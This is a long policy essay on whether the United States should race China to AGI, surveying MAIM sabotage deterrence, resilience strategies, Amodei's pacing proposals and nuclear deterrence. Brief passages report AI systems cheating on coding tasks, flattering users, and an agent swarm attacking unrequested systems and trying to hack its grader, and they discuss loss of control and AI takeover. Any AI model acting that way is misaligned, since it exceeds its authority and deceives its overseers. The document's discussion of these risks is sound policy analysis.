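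Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a similar argument in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were concentrating on spreading useful AI through the economy. They expect China and the United States to compete in AI, as in other fields, but reject the narrower claim that both governments are trying to reach AGI first because it would bring dominance. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) likewise finds that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership in AI.

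If the main contest is among American companies, the remedy could be simpler than a treaty. Suppose OpenAI wants three more months to test a model but fears that Google or Anthropic will release one first. Congress could require all three to do the same testing, so none would fall behind the others by doing it. This would not require China's agreement or inspections of Chinese data centers.

China may still be in the race even though it has no Manhattan Project for AGI. The United States has no such project either, and its companies are trying to build AGI with private money. Transformer notes that the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build it too, though they invest far less than US companies. One of these Chinese companies could succeed even if its government never makes AGI a national goal, and the government could still adopt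 that goal later.

A country can also catch up without racing. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind and keep working at their present pace, a three-month delay for testing would halve the American lead, and a year-long halt would put American companies six months behind.

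## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, even if the first state to reach it will dominate the rest and China wants to be that state. They wrote a month after the U.S.-China Commission had asked Congress for a program like the Manhattan Project. They adopt two assumptions from advocates of racing without defending them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. They then ask what else would have to be true if both assumptions hold.

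### Three dangers that follow from the prize

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it raised military power very suddenly and could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If that power grew slowly, other states would build their own systems or step in before the lead became unbeatable.

The first danger they describe is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would see the project as a threat to their country's survival and would have to act before the Americans finished it. They might try a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centers and chip factories, or even a small nuclear strike, betting that the United States would not respond with its full arsenal.

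Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centers, their electricity use and the movements of leading researchers would be hard to hide, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

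Espionage also undermines the case for racing. China could keep up cheaply by stealing American research, which would erase the lead, but if it can't steal the research, it has more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder, but it would also make an attack easier because there would be fewer targets to hit.

A fourth possibility is that China sees the threat clearly but does nothing, because it fears retaliation or doubts that an attack would work. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, give several reasons to expect this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, a strike might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues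 think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The risk of attack would then peak late in the race, when the leader had the least time to reassure anyone.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that anyone who expects AGI to give a decisive military advantage should worry about it more than someone who does not. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would have to outclass every other advanced AI in the world as well as every army. That suggests improvement as rapid as in an intelligence explosion, when control is hardest to keep.

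The third danger, described in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Hyperpower scenario, is that whoever controls the winning system also takes power at home. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short public version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that held such a system, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers are expected to refuse illegal orders. A hurried, secret program leaves the public out of choosing those principles. James Fearon doubts that AGI would be decisive at all, but he writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that if it did confer godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could hold even their own government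 to account.

This third danger matters most to people who, like Aschenbrenner, want to race for democracy's sake. A government that cared only about national survival might accept it. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that the United States would still be a democracy after winning.

### What haste does to safety

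Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum widen the list of dangers and explain why a technical fix would not remove them. They describe five kinds of catastrophe, each able to kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A small group uses obedient AI to take power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes pile up until institutions collapse.
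- People hand over one decision after another to machines, because competition rewards it, until they no longer control their own societies.

If researchers worked out how to make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, that would deal with the first catastrophe but leave the other four. Preventing those depends largely on laws, treaties and public institutions, which people cannot develop much faster just because AI is advancing quickly. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend six months of an American lead on safety therefore looks less reassuring, since six months may be enough for a set of experiments but is very short for negotiating a treaty.

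Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument that safety researchers need the most capable systems to study. They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability that the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests to detect when a system is about to exceed that level. These tests help only if the developer can then stop, which is very hard in a race. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, they get six months instead of a year.

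That last step assumes that safety research does not also speed up. If AI systems did most of the research, six months might produce as much safety work as a year had before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that competitors would put most of their AI labor into building stronger systems. This seems likely, but it depends on what their leaders choose, and a government running its own program could reserve a fixed share of its chips for safety.

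Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offers evidence that competition already has this effect. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, published in September 2025, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Better procedures might explain some of this change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people caught widely used coding systems cheating on the problems they were supposed to solve. Security also lagged behind the companies' own forecasts. They expected to have extremely powerful systems within months or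 years, but RAND researchers had found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers.

This evidence concerns companies competing for customers. A government program would not face commercial release deadlines, but it would face pressure from generals if China's system was better. Brundage expects the consequences to grow as AI moves into national security. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do great damage before any human understands what is happening. He compares this to the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

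Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, disagrees about speed. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do and may guess wrong. A faster transition could shorten that period. Her argument depends on governments being able to track one another's progress, for instance through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to one that is not. She therefore favors development that is both fast and visible, and a secret national project would not be visible.

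Rendall and colleagues, writing from international relations, count losing as a separate danger of racing. A country can race and still lose, though advocates tend to treat defeat as the result of failing to race. If its racing prompted a slow-moving rival to speed up, it may have brought the defeat on itself. They add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could look at the same evidence, each decide that it was ahead, and each enter a crisis expecting to win.

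### How the belief could make itself true

Another argument against racing is that it can create a rival that did not already exist. Suppose that Beijing has no crash program for AGI. Washington believes that AGI will be decisive and that China must want it, so it starts its own program and announces that it intends to win. Chinese officials can conclude that the Americans may know something about AGI that China does not, and that they mean to use it to dominate China. Beijing then starts a program. American intelligence reports it, and the officials who had said that China was racing take this as proof.

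Although the belief about the rival has come true, the belief about what winning would bring may still be false. Both countries could spend a decade and a trillion dollars on the race and find that AGI had made them richer without changing the military balance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways a sprint by one side could provoke the other to race. It makes racing look necessary, and it persuades the other side that mutual restraint was never possible. They thought in 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. If they were right, there was still a race to prevent. But if China had already committed itself to racing, an American sprint could not have provoked it, and this part of the case against racing would largely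 fail.

The idea predates current AI systems. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and warned of careless development and conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warned that the story of an AI arms race rested on a mistaken view of the risks and was creating new ones.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for stability than how close it is or what it can do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence has the same motive to attack as one that is right. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has limited control over this, because AI companies need to impress investors and their claims get much more attention.

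Mueller argues that fear gives a state a motive to attack, but war also requires deterrence to fail, and between great powers deterrence usually holds because the harm from war is so obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, such as sabotage, which seem low-risk but could escalate. He also thinks China might prefer to be a fast follower, in which case an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy.

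A similar loop can run inside one country. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (Anton Leicht, March 2025) examines predictions that national-security agencies will soon take charge of AI. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to those agencies. Many of the people predicting it stand to gain. Established AI companies would get a relationship with the government that newcomers could not match, and defense contractors would get contracts. Safety advocates might gain support from Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product but would agree to regulate a strategic weapon. Other organizations rewrite their proposals to fit the predictions, so money and policy move in the predicted direction without much debate about whether they should.

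Leicht accepts that the predictions might be correct. At the time he saw little sign of a military takeover, and he thought private investment and competition gave Washington good reasons to leave the industry alone. He worried that the change would be hard to undo, because once the work is secret, outside experts can no longer say that the threat is exaggerated. Secrecy would also reinforce the loop between countries, since a rival that can't see what a program is for will probably assume the worst.

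### Whether critics can use both objections

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on AGI giving a decisive advantage, which Arbel, Tokson and Fearon deny or doubt. If AGI spreads gradually and every major power soon has it, China has no reason to bomb a data center, and no American faction could use it to overrule Congress. Critics can still fairly combine the two objections by arguing that racing is too dangerous if the advantage is real and pointless if it is not. But they cannot consistently tell a government that the advantage is almost certainly an illusion and also that a war over a real one is likely.

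The earlier inequality shows what happens when someone tries. There, p was the chance that AGI is decisive, d was how much racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory, and L and M were the losses from that victory and from a catastrophe. Now split the added risk of catastrophe in two. Let k₁ be the risk that racing adds if AGI is decisive, and k₀ the risk it adds if AGI is not. Racing is worthwhile if

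p × d × L > [p × k₁ + (1 − p) × k₀] × M

If every danger depended on the prize, k₀ would be zero and p would cancel out. Doubts about the prize would then shrink the benefit and the danger of racing by the same proportion, so they would not strengthen the critics' case. With the earlier values (d = 0.2, L = 100, M = 150), racing would be wrong only if it added more than about 13 percentage points of risk in a world where AGI was decisive, however likely that world was.

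But some of the danger remains even if the prize is not real. Companies cut corners for market share, and Brundage says his argument does not depend on any concept of AGI. Leaders can also start a war over a weapon that would never have worked. Suppose the prize has a 10 percent chance of being real and k₁ is 10 percent. If k₀ is zero, racing brings an expected benefit of 2 units and an expected harm of 1.5, so the government should race. If k₀ is half a percent, the expected harm rises to about 2.2 and the government should not race. With the same k₁ and k₀, a government that gave the prize a 50 percent chance of being real would still race, because the expected benefit would be 10 and the expected harm about 7.9. Doubt about the prize therefore helps the critics only because some of the dangers do not depend on the prize.

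Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not fully account for how doubt about a decisive advantage also reduces some of the dangers of racing. They first assume that the winner would gain such an advantage, and argue that the dangers make racing less worthwhile. They then argue that the advantage is doubtful, which makes winning less valuable, but they do not lower their estimate of the dangers. Much of their case survives, because three of their five catastrophes could happen without a decisive advantage and a fourth, war, requires only the belief in one. But the fifth, a small group seizing power, should count for less if the advantage is doubtful.

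### If only one side holds back

Advocates of racing reply that if the United States stops and China does not, the world still gets a dangerous superintelligence, and the United States has given up its lead for nothing. Katzke and Futerman show the strength of this reply with an example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, despite the 10 percent risk to humanity's survival.

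The example counts only one of the three dangers. Suppose there is also an 8 percent chance that China attacks first and, if the system works, an 8 percent chance that a faction uses it to seize power. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 76 percent, so going ahead now carries a 24 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for holding back. Someone who thinks a coup is much less bad than extinction would give it less weight, which could make going ahead the better choice again.

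The reply is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A Chinese superintelligence could escape control whatever the United States did. But if the United States has no superintelligence project, there is none for China to attack or for an American faction to seize. The United States might then be tempted to attack China's project instead.

The answer depends most on what China would do. If American restraint cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5, holding back would be safer even in the original example. But if Chinese leaders saw restraint as an opportunity and the chance rose to 30 percent, going ahead would be safer even with all three dangers counted. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by proposing that both sides hold back and check on each other. They believe both sides would prefer this to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what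 a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They argue that no government can be certain of that, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could share what it learns about keeping control of a superintelligence, even if no other country did the same, because no state wants its rival to lose control of one. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Those locks did not make warheads more powerful, but methods that make AI more obedient often make it more useful too, so sharing safety research might give away some of the country's lead.

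## The case for competing without a sprint

Several writers accept that the United States and China will keep competing over AI, even if one shares its safety research with the other, but think that an all-out race to AGI would make even the leading country less secure. They disagree about what should replace the race, and a government could not adopt all of their proposals at once.

### Deterrence by sabotage

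*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each state deters the other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacks can expect its own destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

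Katzke and Futerman count this kind of attack among the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that China would have a reason to stop an American superintelligence project, whether it expected the Americans to keep control of the system or lose it, and that the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. But they think that if both governments expect sabotage, neither will start the sprint.

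The attacks they have in mind escalate in steps, starting with spying on a rival's laboratories. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt a training run so that the finished model falls short of its makers' expectations. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, and then missile strikes, which they think states would probably not need. The last step is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

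Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation because large AI projects are hard to protect. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A foreign intelligence service could still blackmail its employees, and saboteurs could get to it during construction.

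They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites would easily detect and China would respond to. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. The threat of sabotage is meant to provide the enforcement that a treaty lacks and to give each side leverage to demand inspections. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, because states that wanted the benefits of stronger AI would gradually open their projects to inspection to avoid sabotage.

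### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, criticized MAIM with two colleagues before proposing an alternative in RAND's newsletter on AGI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

Errors would add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each government reviews the evidence every month and has a 2 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to succeed. If the errors are independent, each government has about a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm over five years, and there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one of the two governments will have a false alarm. Most false alarms might lead to nothing worse than more spying, but MAIM works only if both governments are prepared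 to act on an alarm.

Even with good intelligence about a rival's progress, a government would have to decide which advance would justify an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", none of which obviously justifies a strike. Waiting for certainty is risky, because a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the attack. Each side would then have a reason to hide its progress and sprint through the last stage, which MAIM was supposed to deter.

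Mazarr also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker than the others, because an attacker who only wanted to stop one dangerous project would not need to destroy every data center if the project depended on a few enormous ones. The objection would hold if developers learned to spread training over many ordinary sites.

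He worries most about escalation. Two governments that watch each other for signs of a breakthrough, both ready to attack, could end up in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues want to lower this risk by having states agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, build data centers far from cities, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They note that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. But this cover weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because if a laboratory blames its own engineers for a failed run, its government learns nothing about the rival's resolve. And once governments know that sabotage is common, they may blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

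Mazarr argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons gets the Cold War backward, because MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to go first. Peace then rested on a secure second strike, the ability of each side to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first.

### Surviving the race

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways a government can dissuade an attacker from targeting an AGI program. It can make an attack look likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make leaving the program alone more attractive. Threatening punishment works poorly against sabotage because the victim may never learn who did it.

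Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger have developed a strategy, AGI Rideout, that relies heavily on making attacks fail. Nuclear planners say a country "rides out" an attack when it absorbs the first blow and can still fight back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their goal is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

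In their account, the case for a sprint depends on expecting the first state's advantage to be both overwhelming and lasting. If the advantage is lasting but modest, the loser is like a country that buys its jet engines abroad. A loser facing an overwhelming but brief advantage needs only to get through the dangerous months. Under Rideout, the United States would prepare for those months and also make an overwhelming advantage less likely, because American defenses that worked against Chinese AI weapons would reduce what China could do with a lead.

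In the first example of the earlier inequality, racing brought an expected benefit of 2 units and an expected loss of 1.5. If better defenses halved the loss from a Chinese victory, the benefit would fall to 1 unit. The government should then stop racing, even though China is just as likely as before to get there first.

Rideout offers less protection against an accident at home. American companies would keep their present pace, and if one lost control of a powerful system, resilience might limit the damage but would not prevent the loss of control. A country also could not ride out an attack that destroyed its ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is most convincing for the large range of futures in which AGI is dangerous but not all-powerful.

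Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), applies similar reasoning to accidents. It describes AI competition as partly a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex technological systems. Suppose AI that helps run the power grid fails seriously in two countries. One has trained operators and manual backups and is using AI again in a week, while the other bans it from the grid for two years. The first country may gain more from AI overall, even if the second had the better model.

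Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", also centers on resilience. It adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs, which Washington would back by being open about its own posture. The two countries could start by cooperating against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and harden its infrastructure and society against attacks and failures.

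Mazarr bases this on a different picture of the technology from the one behind MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, strong in some fields years before others, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. The serious dangers would be separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a water system, and bombing Chinese data centers would not help with those. If an intelligence explosion compressed the change into months, the promises he proposes would have to hold when each side had the most to gain from breaking them. Mazarr admits that leaders who merely believed in such a sudden jump might act rashly, which is why he wants reassurance to start early.

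He recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them, but he also wants the United States to be transparent. These goals conflict because a Chinese analyst who finds a concealed data center cannot know whether the Americans hid it from saboteurs or from inspectors.

The conflict with MAIM is sharper because Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want AI infrastructure to be able to withstand an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying these projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. Protecting data centers makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less effective against a government that really is trying to dominate.

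### Making the competition easier to read

All of these strategies would be easier if governments could see what their rivals were doing. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector can tell a uranium enrichment plant from a hospital, but military and civilian AI often work the same way and are deeply entangled. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would also reveal a country's military and commercial secrets.

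Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI before trying to limit it. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that outsiders can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help with the cost of meeting the standards.

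This could ease the security dilemma, since a government that can recognize its rival's military systems has less reason to fear every data center. It would do less about a race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive lead to begin with a system that automates AI research at a private company, and such a system would ordinarily count as civilian. A state that wanted a secret weapon could also leave off the watermark, so the cartel would need to detect cheating and make exclusion from its markets costly enough to deter it.

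Sarah Kreps also wants rivals to see more of each other's progress, but she wants AGI to arrive sooner, to shorten the uncertain period before it. She expects AGI, which she defines as a general engine of prediction and planning, to help calm crises. Leaders could use it to estimate the damage from sanctions or the chance that a blockade would spread into a wider war. Rivals would build separate systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. If both sides' systems predicted roughly the same consequences from a given move, the rivals would be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted.

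Kreps suggests auditing hardware and monitoring energy use to make progress visible without exposing companies' secrets. But her case for speed depends on AGI being far away. In 2025 she assumed it would take 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long and dangerous period to shorten. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, hurrying would remove only a year or two of uncertainty and take away time that safety researchers badly need.

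Her historical example is also awkward. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises came after the atomic bomb had been built. The two countries needed many more years to learn what the bomb meant for their relations, and faster progress in physics would not obviously have shortened that time.

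### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The idea of slowing down while staying ahead moved from think tanks to the AI companies in 2026. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei took up the phrase. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

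Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

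He proposed three steps without asking companies to stop training models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. He immediately committed Anthropic to this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered agreement. Third, they would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

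In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

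### Does the plan contradict itself?

Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Amodei wrote in September that he agreed with Bessent about the grave danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard finds this inconsistent with Amodei's warnings about safety, because Amodei says there that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems would be obedient tools a government can use to dominate its enemies.

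Amodei is more careful than that in the passage Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones. Someone can consistently fear both outcomes, just as they can fear both that a reckless neighbor's homemade bomb will go off by accident and that the neighbor will use it.

The plan may not give democracies enough time. Amodei thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If American companies were nine months ahead and spent six of those months on safety, they would keep a three-month lead. But he hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If the lead is shorter than that, the rest of the time has to come from China slowing down as well.

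Amodei wants to slow China through export controls on chips while pursuing coordination on safety, but the two may work against each other. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposal as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to China's opposition to American containment. Scott Singer thinks Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could convince China that its chance to act is running out, and so provoke the attack the lead was meant to deter.

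Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the second point with an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Even if safety testing used a tenth of the American total, most of that advantage would remain.

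American restraint might also slow China directly. *America First*, an essay on coordination among American laboratories, suggests that foreign models may depend partly on what American companies release, so slower American progress could slow everyone. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models. DeepSeek released its answer to OpenAI's o1 within four months, which fits the idea, but one case cannot show how much Chinese laboratories could do on their own.

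The two halves of Amodei's position are therefore compatible if the lead is long enough, or if he can lengthen it without provoking China. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing too. Amodei says the company stays near the front so that its safety practices spread to competitors, in what he calls a "race to the top", but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed, and points out that a company can set an example from second place.

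### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, the White House adviser who wants the world to run on American technology, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, presented the question as exposing the companies' insincerity. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that after the November essay Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by backing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

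His September question has a fairly good answer. If one company slowed down by itself, its competitors would overtake it and the frontier would move almost as fast as before. Anton Leicht makes the same point about an industry agreement, which would leave nearly as much risk if a single major developer refused to join. Such an agreement may also break antitrust law. Sacks is right that companies could do more alone, and Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators shows that they can take some steps without permission.

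The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. A rule that makes every company wait equally long tends to preserve their current ranking, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Outside evaluators and audits would also burden a start-up more than a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Some details of the proposal suggest that it isn't a bid for protection. Companies seeking protection usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields them from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from liability. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by applying the rules only to the most powerful systems and letting an independent agency choose the evaluators.

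Karpf distrusts Amodei as much as Sacks does but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. If Amodei's motives are suspect, legislators have a reason to write the rules without him, though his motives don't settle whether frontier AI development is moving too fast.

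## Could AGI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Several of the democracies that Amodei fears China could dominate, including the United States, Britain and France, could answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, and China could do the same if the United States pulled ahead. A country with a lead in AGI could therefore dominate a nuclear power militarily only if it could prevent retaliation. Katzke and Futerman make this a condition of any decisive advantage. They think the United States might win an all-out war with China today but would not risk losing even one major city to do so.

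In a podcast interview posted by Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani says that when two powers each have a secure second strike, attacking first "would be suicidal". A leading power with AGI could try to eliminate its rival's second strike by destroying the weapons, blocking the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. If it failed, it might still be much richer and have the better army, but it could not dictate terms on any issue over which its rival would risk nuclear war.

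### What nuclear weapons changed

James Fearon expects that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" loosely, for everything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have predicted military revolutions from all of them. His central, fairly narrow claim is that AGI will not make a state much better at taking large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one.

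Fearon follows Thomas Schelling in stressing that nuclear weapons were new because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, as well as because of the size of the explosion. He thinks even experts often misunderstand this. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size and quality of its forces compared with the attacker's, and therefore on its population, economy and allies.

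His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. It would be almost helpless against a determined major power without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. America has thousands more warheads and still has not forced it to stop building them. The example is imperfect, because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons and had avoided invasion for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, it counters the economic part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because the American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet an invasion would be extremely dangerous.

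Nuclear powers can still fight each other. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can respond by accepting more risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the strength of its army. Swarms of intelligent drones would greatly help a country in a contest of military strength, but much less in a contest over who will accept more risk.

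### Threats and answers

Fearon complains that the discussion becomes pointless if writers can give AGI any power that physics allows. In his imagined exchange, AGI might hack into a country's nuclear command system, so the country isolates the system from outside networks. AGI might then brainwash or blackmail the system's operators, or even the country's leaders. Fearon has no answer to this, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems.

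If AGI supplied a perfect missile defense, the threatened country could respond by hiding small nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory in advance, since smugglers already get large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. AGI might also detect every such attempt, but Fearon suggests that this would be an extraordinary capability.

The defender does well in this exchange, partly because Fearon writes both sides of it. The defender's countermeasures would also take time. A country might need years to isolate a command system properly or develop a new way of delivering warheads, while an intelligence explosion might take months. Fearon concedes that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organization. But states sometimes start on them early, and he points to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed, apparently in part because it feared American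 missile defenses, which could not stop a torpedo.

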